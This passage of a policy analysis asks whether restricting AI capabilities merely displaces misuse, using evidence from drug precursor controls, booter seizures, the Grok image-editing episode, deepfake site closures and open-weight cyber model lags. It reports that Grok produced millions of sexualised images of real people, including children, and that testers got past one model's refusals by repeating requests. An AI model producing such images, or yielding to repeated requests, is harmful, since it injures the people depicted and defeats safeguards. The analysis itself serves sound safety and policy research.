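A restriction can work at first and then fade as suppliers recover. In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that seem to have provided more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but they found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

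The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly recovered within eighteen. If the 50% fall in admissions shrank steadily to nothing over those eighteen months, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Displacement was low in the summer of 1995 and almost complete by the end of 1996, so any measure of it has to state the period it covers.

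Smaller restrictions on the same drug had less effect on its use. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted the sale of cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that already had a law with those that did not yet have one. The laws cut the number of laboratories by 36%, but the paper found no change in consumption, probably because users replaced nearly all the lost supply with methamphetamine from elsewhere, including Mexico. The laws still had some benefit, since the laboratories produce toxic waste.

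In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 effective. The successful controls took away something producers needed. Others failed because they covered chemicals producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or left producers another supplier. The review cites an estimate that Mexican imports offset 62% to 83% of the price rise that American controls would otherwise have caused. The substitute may have been worse after Canada tightened its rules in 2003, when methamphetamine in the United States at first became purer, apparently because Mexican producers filled the gap.

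The effects lasted longest where producers lacked good substitutes. Methamphetamine producers can change their recipe or move their laboratories, and the effects of most controls on them faded within two years. Cocaine producers have fewer options, and after the United States regulated one of their chemicals in 2006, the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%. It had recovered little or not at all when the data ended eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues think results this striking need confirmation from other countries.

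The closest AI equivalent to a scarce ingredient is the computing power and expertise needed to train a leading model. If only two or three developers have a capability, restraint by all of them could work as the 1995 operation did, until other developers catch up. But drug users soon notice when a supplier closes because they run out and have to buy more, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely.

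Attacks for hire are a closer comparison to AI, because both let people buy a technical capability they lack. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, and some customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or win a game. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that three days later one booter was again among the world's million most popular sites, using a domain that someone had registered six months earlier and left unused.

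*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation. In December 2022 police seized the websites of the 48 largest booters they could reach, about half of those in business. The researchers ran the page that visitors to the seized addresses landed on, which let them record the traffic. They counted attacks using two networks of decoy machines, a security company's alerts, and the booters' own published totals.

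Twenty-five of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% and recovered after about six weeks. Part of that fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

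Displacement was only 10% to 20% when measured by visits to the reopened sites, but it was almost complete within six weeks when measured by attacks, mostly because small new booters opened. A developer or regulator that tracks only the source it closed could underestimate displacement in the same way.

About 25% of the internet addresses that reached the researchers' page had tried more than one seized booter, so Vu and colleagues infer that at least a quarter of users already knew of several. The true share could be higher, because the researchers couldn't see visits to booters that police had left alone. Many customers may have had nowhere else in mind on the day of the seizures, but attacks did not stay down for long. Either those customers found another service or new customers replaced them.

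Warning people about the legal risk can limit attacks even while other sources stay open. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

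Booters can return within hours because their equipment is cheap and a seizure of their web address leaves most of it intact. A website that offers an open-weight model without its safeguards could probably return just as quickly. A developer that keeps its weights private is in a stronger position, because a new web address is not enough to recreate a leading model.

### How close the next source is

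How much a blocked user loses by switching to another AI model depends on the task and the user. A criminal who had to use GLM-5.3 instead of Mythos 5 would lose little if they only wanted to find software flaws, but more if they wanted finished exploits. People who can't run a large open-weight model themselves also lose more.

Blocked users may switch to a method that doesn't involve AI. A fraudster who loses access to a chatbot could write emails by hand, as fraudsters did before chatbots existed. Each email might be as harmful as before, but there would be far fewer of them, so displacement would be low even if every fraudster switched.

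Blocked users are probably least likely to switch when they act on impulse and the closed tool was much easier to use than anything else. Switching is probably most common among determined users who have time to search and can run a comparable open-weight model. If no comparable model exists, even they have nothing equivalent to switch to, so switching starts low and rises as other developers catch up.

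Switching is also most likely to make matters worse when determined actors do it. If they move from a hosted model to an open-weight one on their own computers, the developer can no longer detect and ban them. The move may slow them down and leave them with a weaker tool, which lowers r, but the loss of monitoring raises it. The evidence from other fields doesn't show which effect is larger for AI.

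## Sexual deepfakes: what happened when one tool opened and one site closed

Two recent events give more direct evidence about switching in AI misuse. In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for anyone to produce sexualised pictures of real people, and about two weeks later it blocked most such requests. Sexualised pictures then became much rarer on X. But when MrDeepfakes, a website where people shared fake pornography of celebrities, closed permanently earlier in 2025, activity on rival forums grew.

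### Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owns X. Its public account on X answers anyone who tags it. A user could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to put the woman in a bikini, and see the altered picture under the original. X introduced a photo-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent, and two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date.

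"Nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, were already easy to find. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Many offer a few free images and then charge as little as $1 per image. A supporter of the no-difference argument might therefore have expected Grok to draw people away from these tools and add little misuse.

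The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The other five leading sites averaged 79 an hour. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* treats that as the total for all five, which would make Grok's rate 85 times their combined rate. But Bloomberg's wording, which The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reproduces in full, could also mean 79 for each site, which would make Grok's rate 17 times their combined rate.

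Outsiders can count only the images a site displays, and nudify tools usually give theirs to the customer in private. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 sites that could make such images and together had 40.1 million visitors a month. If one visitor in ten made a single image, these sites would have produced about 5,500 an hour, nearly as many as Grok. Oh's comparison therefore shows that Grok dominated among the images people could see, but not necessarily among all the images made.

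The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time and classified 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, analysed another 20,000 images for the research group AI Forensics, using different definitions from the Center's.

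| Source of count | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
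| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

With a random sample of 20,000, sampling error would move the 65% by less than one percentage point, so the definition matters far more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images of invented people as well as real ones. It also includes images that people requested of themselves, as some adult performers did to attract attention. Grok usually refused to produce full nudity on X, so most of the 3 million images were probably milder than what a nudify site sells.

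Even so, Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, by Conger and colleagues' cautious estimate. It had posted only 311,762 images of any kind in the previous nine days, so its output of sexualised images on X rose by at least 1.5 million. For substitution to cancel this out, people would have had to make 1.5 million fewer such images with other tools. Nobody has published weekly figures that could rule this out, but substitution on that scale seems unlikely. Many users were joining a craze, and a private app can't post its results under a woman's own photo, where she and her followers will see them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive.

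### What the restrictions stopped

X restricted Grok in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it blocked requests to undress real people. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block covered altered photos worldwide but covered newly generated images only where they were illegal.

By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to under 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The number of such images must have fallen further than the share, because fewer people could use the tool. Verified users, who pay for X, had made 22% of the images before the first restriction. If they kept making the same number and nobody else subscribed, Grok would have made 22 images for every 100 it made before, and at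 most two would have shown people in minimal attire, down from 53, a fall of about 96%.

The restrictions may not explain all of this fall. AI Forensics took its second measurement around the time the second limit arrived, so X had probably added other safeguards by then, or interest had faded. Indicator had predicted in *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* that the bikini requests would "probably peter out" anyway. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. About 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Some demand therefore outlasted the craze, and the restrictions were still blocking it.

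Grok continued to dress women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X. More importantly, the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, so a blocked user's nearest substitute was another product from the same company, where they could make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, and that users of the website had made far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, than Grok posted on X.

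Nobody has tracked how many blocked users moved to that website or to other private tools. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* describes X users who asked Grok which app was best for undressing people and received links to nudify sites. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted to use the apps or advertise them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's traffic figures are averages for December to March, so they can't show whether visits to nudify sites rose in mid-January.

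Some public substitutes were too small to replace Grok. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found 24,105 AI-made images and videos on a 4chan board where people post photos and ask others to make sexual images from them. These appeared over 41 days from 27 January, at about 590 a day. The Center estimated that Grok had been producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Even if every item on the board had come from a request by someone whom X had blocked, the board would have replaced only about 0.2% of that number. It could have replaced a larger share of the harm, because its images are more explicit and a third of the items are videos.

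### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes itself grew out of a ban on another site. In February 2018 Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, and MrDeepfakes opened about a week later. Many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). At its peak in 2023 the site held 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people.

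On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the two events were connected.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the vote and the closure as one event and examines what happened on 4chan and two large pornography sites, named only as Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. All three sites have sections where people post or request deepfakes, as well as many sections for other pornography.

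To estimate what would have happened without the event, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they found a weighted average of the same site's other sections that closely matched its weekly activity before 28 April. Let Y be the deepfake section's activity in a later week, X₁ to Xₙ the activity of the other sections in that week, and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The estimated effect is

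Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ).

This is the true effect only if the deepfake section would have continued to follow the weighted average.

They counted new posts and newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. On 4chan, where users are anonymous, they counted only posts. These came from the request board that Cui and colleagues later studied, where 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts were requests for deepfakes. The data covered 48 weeks, 23 of them after the event.

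To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it were the affected one. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the weighted average fitted after the event than before. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections compared, so ranking first among 50 gives a p-value of 0.02.

| Site and section | Measure | Average gap per week | p-value |
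|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |

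The increases were large on two of the sites, at about half of the average weekly posts in Website A's deepfake section and about a third of those on the 4chan board. The 4chan board ranked first among the ten sections compared, but with so few sections the p-value could not be lower than 0.100. Website B's users choose their own tags, so some of the changes there may be in labeling rather than content.

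The increases on other sites are too large to be explained mainly by users moving from MrDeepfakes, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that its closure mainly displaced activity. MrDeepfakes attracted 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or roughly 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. If former MrDeepfakes users were responsible, they must have become far more active after they moved. As with the suicide figures for Northern Ireland, an implied displacement rate of several hundred per cent suggests that there was another cause.

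Better AI tools are one possible explanation. The comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, so they would not reflect anything that made deepfakes in particular easier to produce or more popular during 2025. Website A's increase also began in mid-March, before the vote and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British law with a deadline of 16 March. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April because of an incident, which makes its figures harder to interpret. Most requests there seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends and classmates, whom MrDeepfakes did not allow as targets.

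The study is better evidence that the event did not deter people on other sites. If the new law or the closure had deterred them, activity should have fallen below the weighted average, but it was not significantly lower in any section. The study tested the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself, because the Act gave platforms until May 2026, well after the data end, to set up a process for removing images.

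### Why the results differ

The two cases differ partly because researchers looked in different places, as they did with the booter seizures. The Grok figures cover the source that X restricted but not alternatives such as nudify apps, where visits may have risen in January 2026. The MrDeepfakes figures cover only the alternatives and leave out the site itself, where posts fell to zero.

The users probably differed too. Using Grok took one short reply and no skill, and the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 accounts. Many were probably opportunistic users who would not have looked for a nudify site. Making videos for MrDeepfakes had long required face-swapping software and considerable technical expertise. Someone who had learned to do that and enjoyed other members' approval would have had more reason to look for a new forum.

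X controlled both the tool and its audience, so it could also restrict them together. Closing MrDeepfakes removed a place to share images and advice, but its members still had their software, and larger forums were already open. Website A's deepfake section has had 12,151 contributors, more than six times as many as MrDeepfakes.

The tools are much harder to withdraw when their weights are open. Cui and colleagues attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images on the 4chan board to the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight models, and 66.5% of the videos to another open-weight model, Wan. They also examined 1,451 sexually explicit adapted models that users had shared. Almost all were available from one archive, whose operators had preserved many that other sites had deleted. After the model-sharing site CivitAI banned deepfakes of real people, about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging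 Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

The two cases differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. A better test would be for xAI to block sexual images of real people on Grok's website, which has no built-in audience, while researchers tracked weekly use of the nudify sites.

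## How capabilities spread and what a delay is worth

An attacker who can't find an equivalent model today may find one next year. The third premise of the no-difference argument is that the capability will soon spread anyway, and supporters of release conclude that a restriction only postpones the harm. Recent experience mostly supports this premise, since open-weight models have tended to match the best closed ones within months. But postponing harm is valuable in itself, and it can be very valuable if people use the time to prepare.

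### How a capability gets out

Keeping a model's weights private stops the public from downloading it, but rival developers may still work out how to build an equivalent. They train similar models on similar data, and when a leader announces a success, they learn that the goal is within reach. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had announced o1, its first reasoning model, only four months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

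Publication makes such work easier. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that some gains in capability come from the software around a model, such as tools and a system for dividing up long tasks. Once people know how that software works, anyone can copy it. A security patch can also reveal a way to attack, because it shows a careful reader what was wrong. In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 studied Firefox patches that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

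A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) treats the claim as unproven. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude helped Moonshot, another Chinese company, make Kimi K3, but writes in *On Kimi K3* that it was far from the only factor. According to the newsletter Interconnects, companies that sell practice tasks for training AI also help trailing developers by selling them, at a steep discount, the same tasks they first sold to the leading developers for enormous sums. Stopping distillation would therefore slow trailing developers but not stop them.

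Theft is faster than any of these, because the thief gets the finished model and can remove its safeguards. The Financial Times has reported gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection against state-backed spies, according to To Thema Online's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου*. A spy agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so it might have the capability long before the public did.

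No developer can control what its rivals release. Axios reported in August 2026 that some American companies were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese companies pressed ahead and tuned their open-weight models for cyber work. Prices were also falling. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of long simulated attacks in which a model may process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. A run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable at these attacks, cost $1.19.

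### Why leaders can stay ahead as capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. Better chips and training methods let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect). They also let every developer, including the richest, get more performance from its budget (the performance effect).

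A simple model shows how the two fit together. Let B be a developer's budget and E the amount of useful training that each pound buys, so that the developer can do B × E of training. If a capability requires an amount K, a developer can reach it when

B ≥ K / E.

As E rises, the budget needed for that capability falls, and more developers can afford it. But B × E also rises for the developer with the largest budget, which can reach capabilities that nobody had before. Suppose the flaw-finding model cost £100 million to train and E doubles every year. After three years, a rival could train an equivalent for £12.5 million, but a leader that still spent £100 million could do eight times as much training.

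The third premise can therefore be true of every capability in turn while the leaders keep their lead. Each time they reach a new capability, nobody else has it for a while, and during that time the claim that attackers could get it elsewhere is false. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders have a particular duty to look for dangers and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

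An older capability can still be dangerous even if the leader stays ahead. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, the existence of a better model doesn't make that person less dangerous.

### How long the lag is

Sebastian Raschka, who researches language models, measured the general lag between closed and open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that Raschka used one fixed index for all the models because the testing company Artificial Analysis often changes its main index of model performance. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the release of its weights and the earlier release of a publicly available closed model that had already scored at least as well. The lag was two to six months for most of the major open-weight models.

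The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, although neither its score nor the closed model's had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it is lowest on the day a model is released.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities. According to its account of the method, it combined about fifteen tests into one score, and most of them measure how well a model can build exploits. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.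 Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, when the same comparison would have given a lag of about four or five months.

AISI compared release dates instead. It tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag behind closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it seems to have shrunk.

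The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a further estimate, by the firm Lyptus Research, based on how long human experts need for the tasks a model can complete. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared tests with published questions and tests with secret ones in *How far behind are open models?*

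| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General performance, best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General performance, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber tests, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
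| Tveit Ihle | Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

All these figures measure how long ago the leading models were at the level open-weight models have now reached, but the third premise is about how long open-weight models will take to reach the leaders' present level. The two periods will differ if the leaders have just made an unusually large advance. AISI saw such an advance in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make a similar one. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview six months later.

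### From test scores to usable harm

The delay before people can do harm may be longer than the lag in test scores. Tveit Ihle's results suggest that some developers of open-weight models train them for the published tests, perhaps unintentionally. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that an American government study found a gap similar to the one on secret questions.

Many people also can't run the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the suggested set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison of open and closed models, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An attacker can rent access to a larger model from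 a hosting company, but the company may then be able to see what they are doing.

Letting a weaker model work longer can also shorten the lag. Lyptus Research found that the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With five times as many tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus also found that the task length models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress. If open-weight models gain as much, an attacker willing to pay for a long run could make up the whole lag, at least compared with someone using a closed model on a small budget.

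The absence of safeguards matters at least as much. AISI's testers met few refusals from the open-weight models, and got past DeepSeek's by repeating the request a few times. If a closed model released in April refuses to attack a hospital and a criminal can't get around its safeguards, an equally capable open-weight model released in August is the first model of that strength the criminal can use for the attack.

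We can't infer much about biology from any of these figures. AISI says its cyber results can't support conclusions about other capabilities, and someone planning a biological attack needs laboratory skills and materials that don't come with the model weights.

### The value of a delay

Suppose that once a capability has spread, people do harm with it at a steady rate of H a year. A delay of L years then averts

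H × L.

L is the time until attackers can get an equivalent from any source. If the company with the flaw-finding model withholds it for two years but a rival publishes one just as good after six months, L is half a year. The formula uses the same L for all attackers, although a restriction may delay some much longer than others. It also leaves out the good that honest users would have done with the model, which must be subtracted from the total. Waiting does, however, keep the choice open, since nobody can recall open weights once they are released.

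If criminals would do £120 million of damage a year with the flaw-finding model, a six-month delay averts £60 million. Over five years the damage would be £540 million instead of £600 million. Now suppose that defenders use the six months to fix the most important flaws, which cuts the later damage to £90 million a year. The five-year total falls to £405 million, so the delay and the repairs together avert £195 million. In general, if preparation lowers the yearly harm from H to H₁, the harm averted over T years is

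H × L + (H − H₁) × (T − L).

The delay is not responsible for all of this if defenders would have made the same repairs anyway, and attacks usually force people to act eventually. The table shows how the value of the delay depends on when defenders start, if the repairs take six months.

| What defenders do | Five-year harm without the delay | Five-year harm with the delay | Harm averted by the delay |
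|---|---|---|---|
| Never make the repairs | £600 million | £540 million | £60 million |
| Make the repairs only if there is a delay | £600 million | £405 million | £195 million |
| Start at once in either case | £465 million | £405 million | £60 million |
| Start only when attacks begin | £465 million | £420 million | £45 million |

The second row might apply if a wave of attacks would leave defenders too busy with emergencies to fix the underlying problems.

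The contrast is sharper when the repairs would end the harm completely. If defenders start repairs at once, the delay would prevent all £60 million of damage. If they wait for the first attack, they would still suffer the full £60 million, because the same six bad months would just come later. So supporters of the third premise are right that some delays achieve nothing, but only when the harm would be temporary and nobody prepares for it.

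### Using the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't limit a capability to a few actors for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls too quickly, but can use the buffer to prepare. She accepts most of the third premise but still thinks the delay is valuable.

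*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what preparation could involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, which means lowering H in the calculation above. Some measures make harmful use less likely, some stop the use from doing damage, and others limit the damage or help people recover. For the flaw-finding model, governments could prosecute people who sell exploits, software companies could repair their programs, and hospitals could keep backups to restore their records after an attack.

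These measures take different amounts of time. A programmer might write a patch in a day, but the Firefox test shows that users remain exposed until they install it. A hospital may need years to replace an old scanner whose software nobody maintains. A six-month buffer would be long enough for some defences and far too short for others. Because of the performance effect, another new capability may arrive before the slower defences are ready.

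The evidence from 2026 on the value of a delay is mixed. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, so they could find and fix flaws before others had a similar model. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. But infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

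So many serious software flaws came to light by October that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush to patch the internet that was straining the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert took the rush as a sign that the system was working. The rush also shows how much repair work remained six months after Mythos Preview. Nobody knows how much worse October would have been if criminals had had an equivalent model in April.

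Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, instead concludes from the short lag that the debate is moot. He agrees with the Five Eyes agencies that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning people, and that organisations must prepare. The advice to prepare is sound, but a short lag makes the debate moot only if nobody can do anything useful in a few months, and organisations that follow the advice can use the extra time.

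### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

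This strongly supports the third premise. If one company had kept its discovery secret and done nothing else, the other would still have made its own. The statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

But we can't tell from this case how soon others will follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the strongest models in the world, and both were deliberately testing what those models could do in cryptography. A group with weaker models might need much longer. The companies are also withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how far apart the two discoveries were.

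The companies tried to lengthen L and lower H. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also told the US government about the findings, backed its call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards, and brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Once a system no longer relies on the weak mathematics, an attacker who rediscovers the weakness can't use it there. The delay could therefore be extremely valuable to an organisation that switches in time, but of little value to one that waits for the first attack.

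The announcement helped rivals, who now know that there is something to find. But few organisations would hurry to replace their cryptography without being told why. Even these two companies, which know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, may need until the middle of 2027 to finish. Many others will take longer, so some may still be exposed when somebody else finds the same weaknesses. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

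### Why one company's delay may gain the world less time

In a second case from the same few weeks, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic aimed to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security around its weights. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

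The six-week delay to one training run may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because most other work continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments, so the run may start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Those methods could recover some of the lost time.

Other companies keep working while one delays. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability on 1 June and its closest rival on 4 June. If Anthropic delays by six weeks, it reaches the capability in mid-July, but the rival still reaches it on 4 June, so the world gains only three days. If the rival would have got there first, Anthropic's delay doesn't postpone the capability's arrival at all. The world gains the full six weeks only if every rival was at least six weeks behind.

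A six-week delay may therefore use up a large part of Anthropic's lead, and be expensive for the company, while giving everyone else only a few more days to prepare. In the worked example, where harm is £120 million a year, delaying the harm by six weeks would be worth about £14 million, and delaying it by three days about £1 million.

A delay may also have benefits beyond postponement. Anthropic's IPO filing linked the delay to protecting its model weights from theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If the extra security stops a spy agency from stealing the next model, it could keep that capability from the agency for months. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, or judge when the security work is good enough.

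Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Because it would bind all of them, the law would remove the problem of the rival three days behind. It wouldn't bind developers in China, but by Amodei's account they are often several months behind, so American developers could still delay for much longer than three days.

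## Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more

A restriction holds back defenders as well as attackers. The fourth premise of the no-difference argument is that defenders need the capability too, and supporters of release expect defenders' use of it to offset much of the harm. Whether it does depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the relative ease of attacking and defending. For the flaw-finding model, the balance depends on how many flaws each side would find without the model, and whether programmers can repair a flaw before a criminal uses it.

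### What each side gains

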